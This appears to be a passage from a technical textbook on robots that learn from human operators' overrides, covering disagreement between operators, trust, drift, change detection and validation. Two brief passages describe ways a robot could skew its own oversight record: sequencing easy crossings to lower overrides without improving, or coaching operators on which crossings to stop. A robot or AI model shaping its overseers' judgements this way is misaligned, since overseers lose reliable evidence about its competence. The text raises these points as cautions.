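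A recording of the operator driving the campus robot across the street is a demonstration, and a supervised crossing in which the operator presses the brake is a correction. An hour of supervised crossings would probably reveal more of the robot's blind spots than an hour of manual driving. But the robot has to get into a risky situation before the operator can correct it. In a game, the risk is only losing points, but on a street someone could be injured.

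## When operators disagree with each other

So far, one operator has supervised the campus robot. When several people share the work, they may respond differently to the same crossing, and the designers have to decide whose responses the feedback profile should predict.

### Two safety drivers in one car

For each of the two safety drivers of the prototype car, Basich and colleagues list the correlation of each of the eleven features with each of three signals, identifying features and signals only by number. Some of the correlations are almost the same for both drivers, and others point in opposite directions:

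| Feature | Signal | Driver 1 | Driver 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.146 | 0.255 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.267 | −0.197 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.108 | −0.237 |
| 11 | 3 | −0.168 | −0.549 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.384 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.379 | −0.372 |

As feature 3 increased, the first driver gave signal 2 more often and the second gave it less often. The two drivers' correlations have opposite signs in 14 of the 33 cells, though many of those correlations are close to zero. The paper concludes that no single feedback model fits everyone. For feature 5, however, the drivers' correlations with all three signals differ by less than 0.06.

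The paper's text says that no correlation exceeds 0.4 in size, but its table contains −0.410 and −0.549, both for the second driver. The error doesn't affect the paper's argument that no single feature explains the overrides.

More importantly, the paper doesn't report how many records each driver produced, or whether the two drove the same roads in the same weather. A driver who rarely drove in rain would show little correlation with rain, whatever they thought of it. Chance could also explain some of the differences. For feature 3 and signal 2, the gap between 0.267 and −0.197 would need about 38 independent records per driver to be statistically significant, and more because it was picked out of 33 cells.

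Two other details call for caution. The second driver's correlations for features 7 and 8 are identical to three decimal places, so either the two features always changed together on that driver's trips or someone copied a row. The paper describes only two kinds of override, braking and accelerating, but the table has three signals. For each driver, the three columns can be multiplied by fixed weights so that they sum to almost zero in every row. This happens when each record has exactly one of the three signals, so one of them may be "no override".

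### Three simulated operators with different reasons

The simulated operators show how such differences can arise. In the problem with the parked truck, Basich and colleagues added a third operator, Rushed, to the cautious and conscientious ones described earlier. All three followed the same basic safety rules, such as stopping the car if it set off without a view of oncoming traffic. Cautious also reacted to bad weather and Conscientious to a vehicle waiting behind, while Rushed took over whenever the car stopped, had been stuck waiting, or failed to go when it had priority.

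Their rules lead to different responses to the same behaviour:

| What the car does | Cautious | Conscientious | Rushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops for oncoming traffic in clear weather, nobody behind | Allows | Allows | Overrides |
| Stops for oncoming traffic in clear weather, a car behind | Allows | Overrides | Overrides |
| Sets off in snow as soon as it sees a clear road | Overrides | Allows | Allows |

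The researchers tested each operator separately. With the software that searches for missing features, the car learned the best level of autonomy in all or nearly all the states it visited, from fewer than 50 signals per operator.

If the three operators had shared one car equally, the override rates in its log would have been about 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3 for these rows. Each operator is almost perfectly predictable, but the combined log looks like that of one erratic person. The missing feature is the operator's identity, which designers can add to the features the software searches, as long as every record includes who was on duty.

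### Experience changes when people step in

Operators also differ in how long they wait before intervening. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels. Of these, 11 were novices, 11 had some knowledge of robotics, and 5 had substantial experience. Each person watched four missions and could intervene once in each by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The robot's behaviour was prerecorded, so everyone saw the same events until they intervened.

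Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. They tended to react to visible signs such as a robot standing still near a wall, while more experienced people gave the robot time to free itself. One experienced participant said afterwards that with more patience they might have seen the robot correct itself.

The researchers then ran each mission forward from the intervention and measured how much of the tunnel the robot went on to explore. It covered more ground after help from the experienced and intermediate groups than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. Novices were still confident, rating their interventions 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for the experienced group and 4.2 for the intermediate group. Only 19 of the 27 people gave ratings.

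The published p-values overstate the evidence that experience affects timing. The analysis treats the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four of them, and someone who is impatient in one mission will probably be impatient in the next. The design also can't measure how often people intervene, because nobody could intervene more than once per mission.

The difference in timing affects a competence model's labels. Experienced operators tend to override after the robot is stuck, while novices may override when it would have recovered on its own. The operator who intervenes most readily doesn't necessarily know the robot best. If designers pool overrides from both groups, some will count against the robot in situations it can handle.

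### What pooling hides

Suppose two operators have each supervised the campus robot for 20 crossings in the same situation. Operator A overrode none of them and operator B overrode four. The pooled rate is:

$$\frac{0 + 4}{20 + 20} = 0.10$$

The pooled rate is below the limit of 0.15 used in the navigation experiment. If the designers went by it, the robot could ask to cross alone on every shift, even though B stops one crossing in five. The pooled rate also depends on the rota. It would have been 0.15 if B had supervised three quarters of the crossings.

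Pooling is less harmful when the choice is between supervision and manual control. With an override penalty of 30, a supervised crossing has a cost of 1 with A, 7 with B and 4 under the pooled profile. Manual control has a cost of 10, so supervision is the right choice in all three cases. Pooling would lead to the wrong choice for B only if the penalty were between 45 and 90.

A test that requires 95% confidence rejects the pooled profile only because 40 crossings are too few. With the uniform prior, the probability that the override rate is below 0.15 is 0.97 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.76 for the pooled data, so only A's profile passes. With ten times as many crossings and the same rates, the pooled probability would rise above 0.99 and the profile would pass, even though B would still be stopping one crossing in five.

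The two operators may still have the same tendency to override. If they did, all four overrides would come from one of them about 11% of the time.

### Separate, shared and partly shared profiles

Keeping a separate profile for each operator avoids the error but takes much more data. If each situation needs 18 clean runs to pass the 95% test, four situations need 72 crossings with one shared profile, but 432 with separate profiles for six operators. A new operator's profile would also start at 0.5 in every situation, however well the robot had done with other operators.

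A hierarchical model is a compromise. It assumes that operators' override rates vary around a group average, and it pulls each operator's estimate towards that average, most strongly when the operator has supervised few crossings. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If the rates follow a Beta distribution with mean $\mu$, the estimate for operator $j$, who made $k_j$ overrides in $n_j$ crossings, is:

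$$\hat p_j = \frac{m\mu + k_j}{m + n_j}$$

The number $m$ is the weight of the group average, measured in crossings. It should be large if operators are much alike and small if they vary widely. With $\mu = 0.10$ and $m = 20$, the estimate for A is $(2+0)/40 = 0.05$ and the estimate for B is $(2+4)/40 = 0.15$. Other values of $m$ give results anywhere between separate and pooled profiles:

| Profile | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
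|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0 | 0.20 |
| Hierarchical, $m = 5$ | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Hierarchical, $m = 20$ | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Hierarchical, $m = 100$ | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Pooled | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Strictest operator's | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If $m$ is above 20, B's estimate falls below the limit and the robot gets through on the strength of A's clean runs. The choice of $m$ therefore decides the outcome, and two operators provide very little information about it. One way to estimate it is to compare the variance of the observed rates, 0 and 0.20, with the variance that chance alone would produce:

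$$\text{observed: } 0.02 \qquad\qquad \text{by chance: } \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{20} = 0.0045$$

The observed variance is more than four times as large, which corresponds to $m \approx 4.5$. But the log is only 2.2 times as probable with $m = 5$ as with identical operators, and 1.8 times as probable with $m = 20$. The estimate would be much more useful with a dozen operators. Until then, it is safer to use a small $m$ for any decision about more autonomy, and to check whether a larger $m$ changes the decision.

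The main advantage of the hierarchical model is that it gives a new operator a sensible starting point. A third operator with no crossings would start at 0.10 instead of 0.5. But that value comes from only two operators, who are a poor guide to a third.

The robot can also share data between operators by grouping those who behave alike. *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (2020) describes a system that learns from several teachers, with each answer labelled by teacher. It learns a distribution over ways of acting rather than over people, because two teachers who always act the same way would otherwise count as different. If a campus had six operators but only two styles of supervision, the robot could learn two profiles and use a new operator's first few responses to choose between them.

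The last option is to use the strictest operator's profile for everyone. This protects B's preferences, but A must keep supervising crossings that A would have let the robot make alone. It is also biased, because the operator who looks strictest often looks that way by chance. If six operators all had a true override rate of 0.10 and supervised 20 crossings each, the highest observed rate would average 0.19. The robot would usually fail the limit of 0.15, even though every operator's true rate was below it.

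Which operator is strictest can also depend on the action. Cautious is stricter than Rushed about setting off in snow but less strict about stopping. A profile that takes the strictest response to each action can therefore rule out both going and waiting, leaving only manual control.

A hierarchical profile with a small $m$ is the best of these options for operators A and B. It keeps their estimates far enough apart for the planner to treat their shifts differently, while still allowing for the possibility that A will object after 20 clean runs.

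### Learning each teacher's habits

*MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022) models individual teachers to improve what a simulated car learns from them about driving to a ball without hitting obstacles. The teacher watches the car drive and turns a steering wheel to show what it should have done, but the car doesn't respond at the time. Without that feedback, people tend to turn too far or not far enough, and too early or too late.

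Everyone first corrects the same set of recorded drives. For these, a path planner and a controller have calculated the best steering angle at every moment, $o_t$. A neural network learns to predict the difference between that angle and the person's own, $a_t$:

$$d_t = o_t - a_t$$

It makes the prediction from the person's steering shortly before and after time $t$ and a few numbers describing their style. The researchers trained the network on 76 people and then left it unchanged. For each of 42 new people, the style numbers started at the average of the original 76, and the software adjusted only those numbers to fit the person's calibration drives. Starting at the group average and adjusting to each person's data is similar to shrinkage.

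The corrected labels were 37.6% better than the new people's original labels. Cars trained on the corrected labels reached the ball 2.1 times as often as cars trained on the uncorrected ones. The benefit was larger for people who tended to respond late. The learned styles also correlated with how much people over- or under-corrected and how early or late they responded, so the styles captured real differences between teachers.

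A delivery robot could use the same approach for the timing of overrides. Its designers could show each operator recordings with a known moment of trouble and measure how long that person takes to react. If A typically presses the brake one second after trouble starts and B takes three, B's labels should be moved further back in time than A's. The study assumes that a person's style stays constant, though its researchers expect styles to change over longer periods.

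The method can't be used in the same way to decide what is acceptable, because it needs a known right answer for every calibration drive. Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021) acknowledge in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, an earlier pilot with 34 people, that they assume a task has one best solution. Their example is one passenger who wants the scenic route and another who wants the fastest. Their model would treat at least one of these preferences as an error to correct.

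Robots can also try to reduce the differences between operators by training them. *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023) proposes a robot that teaches people to give better demonstrations. Coaching operators to react faster would make their overrides easier to label, but the robot should not coach them on which crossings to stop, because it would then be influencing the evidence used to decide how much autonomy it gets.

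*Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* (Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues) treats differences between people as preferences to learn. When a user intervenes, the household robot learns a feature that explains what went wrong for that user, and changes its behaviour accordingly. In a study with 48 participants, robots that added such features performed better than those that didn't, and people trusted them more. For a competence model, this suggests that operators may need different features as well as different override rates, such as the weather for Cautious and the car behind for Conscientious.

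### Whether there is a true label to recover

Majority voting, weighted voting (which gives more weight to people who seem more reliable) and the Dawid–Skene algorithm all assume that every item has one correct label. But Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge in their review that there is not always an objective truth, for example when people judge the sentiment of a text or the quality of art.

A majority vote among the three simulated operators would accept stopping when nobody is behind, reject stopping when a car is behind, and accept setting off in snow. Each verdict is wrong for one operator. Cautious would still stop the car every time it set off in snow, and a robot that relied on the vote would fail to predict these stops. Combining the labels discards the information the planner needs to predict overrides.

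In some cases, there is still a good argument for assuming a common truth. Whether a robot can get across before a van arrives doesn't depend on who is watching. In the tunnel study, Jiang and colleagues could measure whether an intervention helped, and in one of the four missions the robot did better alone than after people stepped in. When operators disagree about a fact like this, at least one of them is wrong, and pooling their judgements can help to find the answer. A vote may still get it wrong, because if only one of three operators notices black ice, the other two will outvote that operator.

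On other questions, more than one answer can be right. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared people's corrections of a simulated robot arm with what the arm eventually learned to do, and found that the two often favoured different actions in the same states. They think the best explanation is that the tasks had several solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. Similarly, whether a robot should keep a driver waiting to leave a wider safety margin depends partly on how much each person minds delay and risk.

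In the competence-aware framework, Basich and colleagues define the correct signal as a function of the features that one particular human authority uses, so a second operator can have a different correct signal for the same crossing. Designers can therefore keep individual or partly shared profiles of what operators will accept, while pooling evidence about what the robot is physically able to do. The reason field in the log helps to show whether an override concerns the operator's preferences or the robot's abilities.

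Repeated recordings can show whether a disagreement is more than a matter of slips. If two operators have consistencies $c_A$ and $c_B$, and their settled responses are opposite for a share $h$ of the recordings, their answers will differ on this share of them:

$$D_{AB} = \frac{1 - c_A c_B (1 - 2h)}{2}$$

Suppose that repeated answers give the two operators consistencies of 0.9 and 0.8, and that their slips are independent. If they always had the same settled response, slips would still make their answers differ on 14% of the recordings. If their answers actually differ on 30%, then $h = 0.22$, so their settled responses differ on 22% of the crossings, and more data won't remove that disagreement.

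### When someone has to set a rule

Designers can accommodate many disagreements by giving each operator a profile. If one operator prefers the robot to wait a little longer at the kerb, it can do so on that operator's shifts. But before treating a difference as a preference, designers should show both operators the same recordings and ask for their reasons, because one may have noticed a hazard that the other missed.

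Other disagreements should go to someone with the authority to decide for everyone, such as the person responsible for campus safety. That person should decide if the consequences fall mainly on other people, because pedestrians and drivers have not agreed to accept more risk on A's shifts than on B's. They should also decide if operators object to opposite actions, since nothing the robot does would satisfy all of them, or if the robot is about to cross with nobody watching, since a feedback profile can't determine whose standards should apply then.

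The rule should be specific enough for operators to apply in the seconds they have. "Stop the robot if a vehicle is moving towards it and less than 30 metres away" is more useful than "stop the robot if it seems unsafe". Basich and colleagues suggest giving people standard feedback criteria in advance, which would also make their signals easier to compare. Operators should still be free to stop the robot for reasons the rule doesn't mention, or the robot will lose evidence about hazards it can't detect.

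The rule belongs in the autonomy profile, and the designers shouldn't relabel old overrides to match it. If the rule permits a crossing that B has been stopping, B may well keep stopping it, and the planner still needs to predict those stops until B's responses change.

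## When operators change over time

Operator B, who stops one crossing in five, may stop fewer after a month of watching the robot cross safely, or more after a near miss. A feedback profile that gives all of B's past responses equal weight will keep predicting the old behaviour for a long time. Operators' responses can drift because they learn what the robot can do, because their trust changes with its successes and failures, or because they get tired. Their responses may also change because the robot's software has changed.

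### Standards that move with the robot

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that people judge the same action differently depending on what came before it. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. The researchers scripted the dog's moves. In the first two rounds it walked straight through the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best path. In the third round every dog took the detour. After each step, participants moved a slider between −50 for punishment and 50 for praise. These are the scores for the first step of the third round:

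| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the best path | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and criticise it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the learner's current behaviour $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the value of following $\pi$ from state $s$. The advantage of the action is $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. Suppose a hesitant crossing is worth 6 to an operator. If the robot usually stops in the road, which is worth 3, the hesitant crossing has an advantage of 3. If an update makes the robot usually cross briskly, which is worth 9, the same crossing has an advantage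 of −3. The formula also predicts that praise fades once the learner has adopted a good action, because $V^\pi$ catches up with $Q^\pi$. COACH is a learning algorithm built on this idea.

The participants knew from the start whether their dog was supposed to be bad, alright or good, which may have strengthened the effect. Moving a slider also takes less effort than braking a robot. But the result is still a problem for a feedback profile, which depends on the state, the action and the level of autonomy, but not on how well the robot did on earlier crossings.

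### Trust and overrides

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) measured how trust affects interventions. People cleared a table with a robot arm. When the arm reached for a plastic bottle, a can of fish or a wine glass, the person could let it continue or pick up the object themselves. In data from 222 online participants, trust on a seven-point scale rose after the arm succeeded and fell after it failed. The drop was larger when trust had been high.

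In their model, trust $\theta$ determines how likely the person thinks the arm is to succeed, and that belief determines whether they step in:

$$b = S(\gamma\theta + \eta), \qquad P(\text{intervene}) = 1 - S\big(b\,r_{\text{success}} + (1-b)\,r_{\text{fail}}\big)$$

$S$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\gamma$ and $\eta$ are fitted for each kind of object. With a glass, success earned 3 points and failure lost 9, while with a bottle, success earned 1 point and failure earned nothing. If a person's belief that the arm will succeed rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the model's probability of an intervention falls from 0.86 to 0.14 for a glass, but only from 0.35 to 0.29 for a bottle. On a street, growing trust would therefore change override rates most at the riskiest crossings, where the robot also tends to have the least data.

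The model's fit to the data is weak evidence for it. Its log-likelihood was −153.37, against −156.40 for a version without trust, and a standard penalty for its extra coefficients would roughly cancel that gain. The experiments that followed are more convincing. The arm was equally capable in both conditions and always succeeded, but it moved the glass first in one and the bottles first in the other. Starting with the bottles reduced interventions on the glass by 31% among 201 people online and by 71% among 20 people working with a real arm. Similarly, a campus robot could lower its override rate in heavy traffic by making a series of easy crossings first, without getting any better at crossing.

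Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, asked 21 roboticists to supervise a simulated drone that followed roads and coastlines. Their intervention rate during a task correlated strongly with the trust they reported afterwards. When they repeated the same five one-minute tasks, their trust ratings differed significantly from the first time, but their intervention rates did not (p = 0.14). This result doesn't show that intervention rates were stable, because participants had only a few minutes of practice between the two attempts. They also had an average of four years' experience programming robots, so they may have started with realistic expectations. In addition, supervisors have to steer a drone back when it loses the coastline, whether or not they trust it.

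Xu used these data to build OPTIMo, a model that estimates a person's trust every few seconds. It updates the estimate from the robot's recent performance, and then checks it against the person's interventions and any trust ratings. For time step $k$, the probability of an intervention is:

$$P(\text{intervene}) = S\big(\omega_b + \omega_t\,t_k + \omega_d\,(t_k - t_{k-1}) + \omega_e\,e_k\big)$$

Here $t_k$ is current trust, and $e_k$ records outside reasons for taking over, such as a change of destination. The four weights differ from person to person. The model can represent a person who steps in because their trust has just dropped, even though it is still fairly high.

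Designers could add estimated trust to the features of a feedback profile. They should first check whether it predicts overrides better than the operator's recent override rate does, because OPTIMo infers trust partly from those same interventions. A simpler feature to try is the number of crossings since the robot last got into trouble.

### Takeover rates as experience grows

Intervention rates can fall as an operator gains experience. In field tests of remote driving, a person drove a car from a distance and a safety driver could take over. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) reports that safety drivers' interventions per 100 km fell steeply over a remote driver's first 400 km and levelled off at about 400 to 500 km. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) reports the largest fall within the first 200 km and little further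 improvement after 500 km.

Here the supervised party was a person learning to drive remotely, so the figures mostly reflect improving performance. The safety drivers may also have become more relaxed, but this cannot be determined from a falling intervention rate alone. Safety drivers intervened more often with inexperienced remote drivers out of impatience on behalf of other road users, and such interventions depend on the safety driver's tolerance as well as on the driving.

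There is less evidence about fatigue. MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on, but either fatigue or rising standards could explain this. Basich and colleagues mention that operators may tire after repeated manual control, or become frustrated when the robot keeps switching between levels of autonomy. In the probit model of takeovers, fatigue would increase the effort term, so operators would override less often without liking the robot's behaviour any better.

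Tiredness also comes back every shift, so a method that only discards old records won't remove its effect. Logging how long the operator has been on duty and using it as a feature is better.

### A simulated operator who improves

Basich and colleagues tested their simulated car with one operator whose consistency started at 0.6, to represent a poor understanding of the car, and rose by 0.1 after each trip. The car learned the best levels about as quickly as with a steady consistency of 0.9 or 1.0, and faster than with a steady 0.8.

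This was a mild test because the operator was perfectly consistent after the first four of 100 trips. On those four trips, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of responses were random, which adds up to one trip's worth if each trip produced the same number of responses. An operator with a steady consistency of 0.9 gives that many random responses every ten trips.

The operator's rules also stayed the same, so every early response that wasn't a slip remained correct. A harder test would use an operator who becomes stricter about left turns after 50 trips, or one who gradually stops paying attention.

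### Whether responses settle

The convergence proof requires the operator's responses to settle eventually. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* argues that they will as the operator watches the robot, as long as the robot's underlying abilities stay fixed. The 2022 article is more cautious, calling this a reasonable assumption. It proposes speeding up the process with a training phase in which the operator can watch the robot and form accurate expectations.

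Even if an operator's responses settle, the estimate can lag behind them. Suppose an operator overrides half of the first 20 crossings and one in 20 after that. The overall override rate will typically take about 90 crossings in total to fall to 0.15. Leaving the responses from a training phase out of the estimate would avoid most of this delay.

A late change is worse because there is more old data to outweigh. If an operator has overridden 5% of 200 crossings and then starts to override 30%, the overall override rate will typically stay below 15% for another 133 crossings, during which the operator will stop the robot about 40 times.

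The condition that the robot's abilities stay fixed is hard to meet, because developers release updates and fleets like the one described earlier retrain their controllers on people's corrections. Basich and colleagues themselves suggest software updates for cases where the robot's model of its own actions is wrong. Each update can start a new period of adjustment.

Even if the robot does not change, an operator's override rate may not settle. If trust falls after every failure and recovers after a run of successes, random failures will keep it fluctuating. The overall override rate may then converge to the operator's long-run average, even though the operator is still wary today after a near miss yesterday. Operators can also settle on the wrong response, for instance by learning not to watch the robot because nothing ever seems to go wrong.

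### Forgetting old responses

The simplest remedy for drift is a sliding window, which keeps only the latest responses in each situation. Rigter and colleagues, for example, use a window of 50 tasks. The window has to be long enough for the decision it supports. Under the uniform prior, 50 clean runs give a probability of 0.93 that the override rate is below 0.05. Reaching 95% takes 58 clean runs, more than this window can hold.

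A window can also change the estimate abruptly. If a window of 20 crossings contains one override, the probability that the override rate is below 0.15 is 0.85. When that override drops out of the window and a crossing without one replaces it, the probability jumps to 0.97. The robot then passes a 95% test, mainly because the old override is no longer counted.

Discounting makes the forgetting gradual. The robot keeps a discounted number of overrides, $K$, and a discounted number of crossings, $N$. After each crossing it multiplies both by a discount $\rho$ and adds the new result, with $y = 1$ for an override and $y = 0$ for a clean run:

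$$K \leftarrow \rho K + y, \qquad N \leftarrow \rho N + 1$$

It then uses Beta$(1+K,\; 1+N-K)$ as the distribution over override rates. However many crossings the robot makes, $N$ cannot exceed:

$$1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

With a discount of 0.95 per response, that cap is 20 responses' worth of evidence. A limit of 0.05 needs 58 clean runs' worth, so the robot can never accumulate enough. However many clean runs it makes, the probability that the override rate is below 0.05 never rises above 0.66. The robot can still accumulate the 18 clean runs' worth of evidence needed for a limit of 0.15, but doing so now takes 41 clean runs in a row.

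The last column of this table shows how long the estimated rate typically takes to reach 0.15 after the true rate jumps from 0.05 to 0.30. In the row without a discount, the robot has already made 200 crossings when the jump happens.

| Discount per response | Most evidence it can hold | Clean runs needed for a limit of 0.15 | Clean runs needed for a limit of 0.05 | Crossings to notice the stricter operator |
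|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No cap | 18 | 58 | 134 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20 | 85 | 51 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 22 | Never enough | 26 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 41 | Never enough | 10 |
| 0.90 | 10 | Never enough | Never enough | 5 |

A robot that detects a change within ten crossings keeps too little evidence to also show that its override rate is below 0.05, whatever discount it uses.

Even when a robot can pass the test for a given limit, it may not pass consistently. With a discount of 0.95, a single override after a long clean record drops the robot below 95% confidence, and it needs about 30 clean runs to recover. If the operator's true override rate is 0.05, well under the limit of 0.15, the robot will pass at most about a fifth of the time.

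Keeping two estimates therefore makes sense. A fast one, with a discount of 0.95, can help the planner choose levels from day to day. A slow one, with a discount of 0.99 or none, can support a request for more autonomy, but only if the fast one shows no sign of a recent change.

Designers must also decide whether evidence should age with each response or with each day. If it ages per response, a clean run from last winter keeps its full weight until the robot meets the same situation again. If it ages per day, the estimate for a rare situation drifts back to the prior, here 0.5. Ageing per day is safer when operators or streets change over time, but it may leave the robot permanently uncertain about rare crossings.

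### Detecting a change

Discounting throws away evidence all the time, even when nothing has changed. A change detector lets the robot keep everything until the responses no longer fit. One standard method, the cumulative sum test, compares two override rates chosen in advance, such as 0.05 for normal behaviour and 0.30 for a stricter operator. The robot keeps a score $Z$, which starts at zero, and updates it after each crossing:

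$$Z \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\; Z + \ln\frac{P(y \mid 0.30)}{P(y \mid 0.05)}\right)$$

An override adds $\ln(0.30/0.05) = 1.79$ to the score, and a clean run subtracts 0.31. If the robot raises an alarm when the score reaches 5, three overrides in four crossings are enough, as are four in eleven. The alarm comes after about 15 crossings on average when the operator has become stricter. When nothing has changed, false alarms are on average at least $e^5$, or 148, crossings apart.

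The test is much slower to detect that an operator has become less attentive than that one has become stricter. Suppose an operator who used to override 5% of crossings gets distracted and now overrides 1%. A test for this change adds only 0.041 to its score for each crossing without an override, so it takes 122 in a row to set off an alarm at the same threshold, and one override cancels 39 of them. Because inattention is also the more dangerous change, designers should check attention directly, for example with recordings of known near misses.

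After an alarm, the robot can start a new count and leave the old records in the log. It can also estimate when the change happened, because the score starts its final rise from zero at about that time.

### Conformal methods for shifting experts

The methods above track one override rate at a time. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) track how wrong a robot's predictions are, and make the robot ask for help when its predictions get worse. Their robot arm learns to imitate a person, who may later change strategy. In one task, the person wipes a line off a surface with a straight stroke and later switches to a zigzag.

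Many earlier methods rely on disagreement between networks, like the doubt measure in *HG-DAgger*. This can fail when the person changes, because networks trained on the same old demonstrations may still agree with each other. Zhao and colleagues use conformal prediction, which sets the width of a prediction interval from past errors. It works in four steps:

1. The robot predicts the person's action and puts an interval of width $q$ around the prediction.
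2. If the person acts, the robot checks whether their action falls inside the interval.
3. It widens the interval after a miss and narrows it slightly after a hit.
4. When the interval gets wider than a set threshold, the robot asks the person what to do.

People give feedback only some of the time, so the size of each update depends on the probability $p_t$ of receiving feedback at that moment:

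$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \frac{\eta}{p_t}\,(\text{miss}_t - \alpha)\,\text{obs}_t$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size and $\alpha$ is the target share of misses. $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the person's action fell outside the interval, and $\text{obs}_t$ is 1 if the robot received feedback. With a target of 10% misses and constant feedback, a miss widens the interval by $0.9\eta$ and a hit narrows it by $0.1\eta$. If feedback comes only one time in ten, these steps become $9\eta$ and $\eta$. Dividing by $p_t$ makes up, on average, for the feedback the robot didn't get.

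Zhao and colleagues prove that the long-run share of misses approaches $\alpha$ for any sequence of actions, so the guarantee holds even if the person changes strategy. It has to be read as an average over which moments bring feedback, since the interval can't adjust without feedback. After the person changed strategy, the robot asked for help more often and learned the new behaviour faster than it did with the comparison methods, both in simulation and on a real arm.

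The guarantee is weak over short periods, as the researchers acknowledge. If errors range from 0 to 1, the step size is 0.1 and feedback comes one time in ten, the share of misses after $T$ actions is within $20/T$ of the target. With a target of 10%, the share after 100 actions could be anywhere from 0 to 30%.

A delivery robot could use the method to predict "no override", "override" or "either", and ask for approval whenever the prediction is "either". Two weaknesses would remain. First, the guarantee limits only the error rate across all situations combined. If one crossing in 200 has both heavy traffic and a poor view, the robot could be wrong at every such crossing and still meet a 10% target. Second, the method requires the value of $p_t$, the chance of feedback. When an operator's attention fades, $p_t$ falls, and a robot that still uses the old value will make its updates too small.

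Conformal prediction is therefore a good way to decide when to start asking again after an operator changes. The planner still needs the override probabilities from the feedback profile to compare the costs of different levels.

### Telling a changed operator from a changed robot

When the override rate jumps from 0.05 to 0.30, the cause could be the operator, the robot or the street. The log of supervised crossings shows the same thing in each case, so designers need other evidence:

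| Evidence | If the operator changed | If the robot changed |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's answers to old recordings | Different from before | The same as before |
| Other operators' override rates | The same as before | Probably changed too |
| When the change began | Could be any time | At or after a software update |
| Crossing speed, stops and near misses | The same as before | Probably different |

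Old recordings are the most useful because the robot's behaviour in them cannot change. Suppose an operator with a consistency of 0.9 judges 40 recordings in spring and again in autumn. Slips alone would change about four of the answers. If 12 change, slips are a very unlikely explanation, because they would produce at least 12 changes only about once in 4,000 times. The direction of the changes shows whether the operator has become stricter or more lenient.

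A new term or the first snow can look like a change in the robot, because every operator's override rate rises while their answers to old recordings stay the same. Designers can check whether a software update is the cause by running the old and new versions on alternate shifts, under supervision and without telling the operator which is which. If the override rates match, the update isn't the cause. The log needs to record the software version for every crossing.

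The robot and its operators can also change together. After an update, operators may watch more closely because they know the robot has changed. If the update improves the robot, the dog-training results suggest that operators will become less tolerant of crossings they used to accept, including those in old recordings. A changed answer about an old recording therefore shows that the operator's standard has changed, possibly because the robot did.

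Which records to discount depends on what changed. If one operator has changed, only that person's older responses are out of date, and the robot can keep everyone else's. If the robot has changed, all operators' responses to the old version are suspect, though they may still be useful. For light traffic with a clear view, the campus robot could keep a quarter of the weight of its 20 crossings after an update. With the uniform prior, that gives Beta(1.25, 5.75), which raises the estimated override rate from 0.09 to 0.18 until new responses arrive. It should keep less weight if the update rewrites how it judges gaps in traffic, and nearly all of it if the update only changes the sound it makes at the kerb.

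## Testing the profile and asking for more autonomy

After nine more runs without an override in light traffic and with a clear view, the campus robot could show with 95% confidence that its override rate in those conditions is below 0.15, and ask to cross alone. Before anyone agrees, the designers should test whether the profile predicts responses it has not learned from, and whether the robot's crossings are safe as well as acceptable.

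### What to hold out

Developers often test a classifier on records they set aside at random. In their 2021 experiments, Basich and colleagues trained the feedback profile on 75% of the data and used the other 25% to validate new features. A random split works for a simulated operator whose rules never change, but real operators have habits, so a random test set closely resembles the training set.

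Log loss makes the difference visible. It is the average penalty for the probability $p_i$ that the profile gave to an override on crossing $i$, where $y_i$ is 1 if the operator did override and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[\, y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i) \,\big]$$

Lower is better, and a profile that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.69. Take operators A and B again, who stopped none and four of their 20 crossings. With add-one estimates, the score depends heavily on the split:

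| Training records | Test records | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| A random half from both operators | The other half | 0.33 |
| All of A's | All of B's | 0.66 |
| All of B's | All of A's | 0.26 |

The profile does worse with new operators than the random split suggests. It averages 0.46 on operators who weren't in its training data, and a profile trained on operator A predicts operator B barely better than chance.

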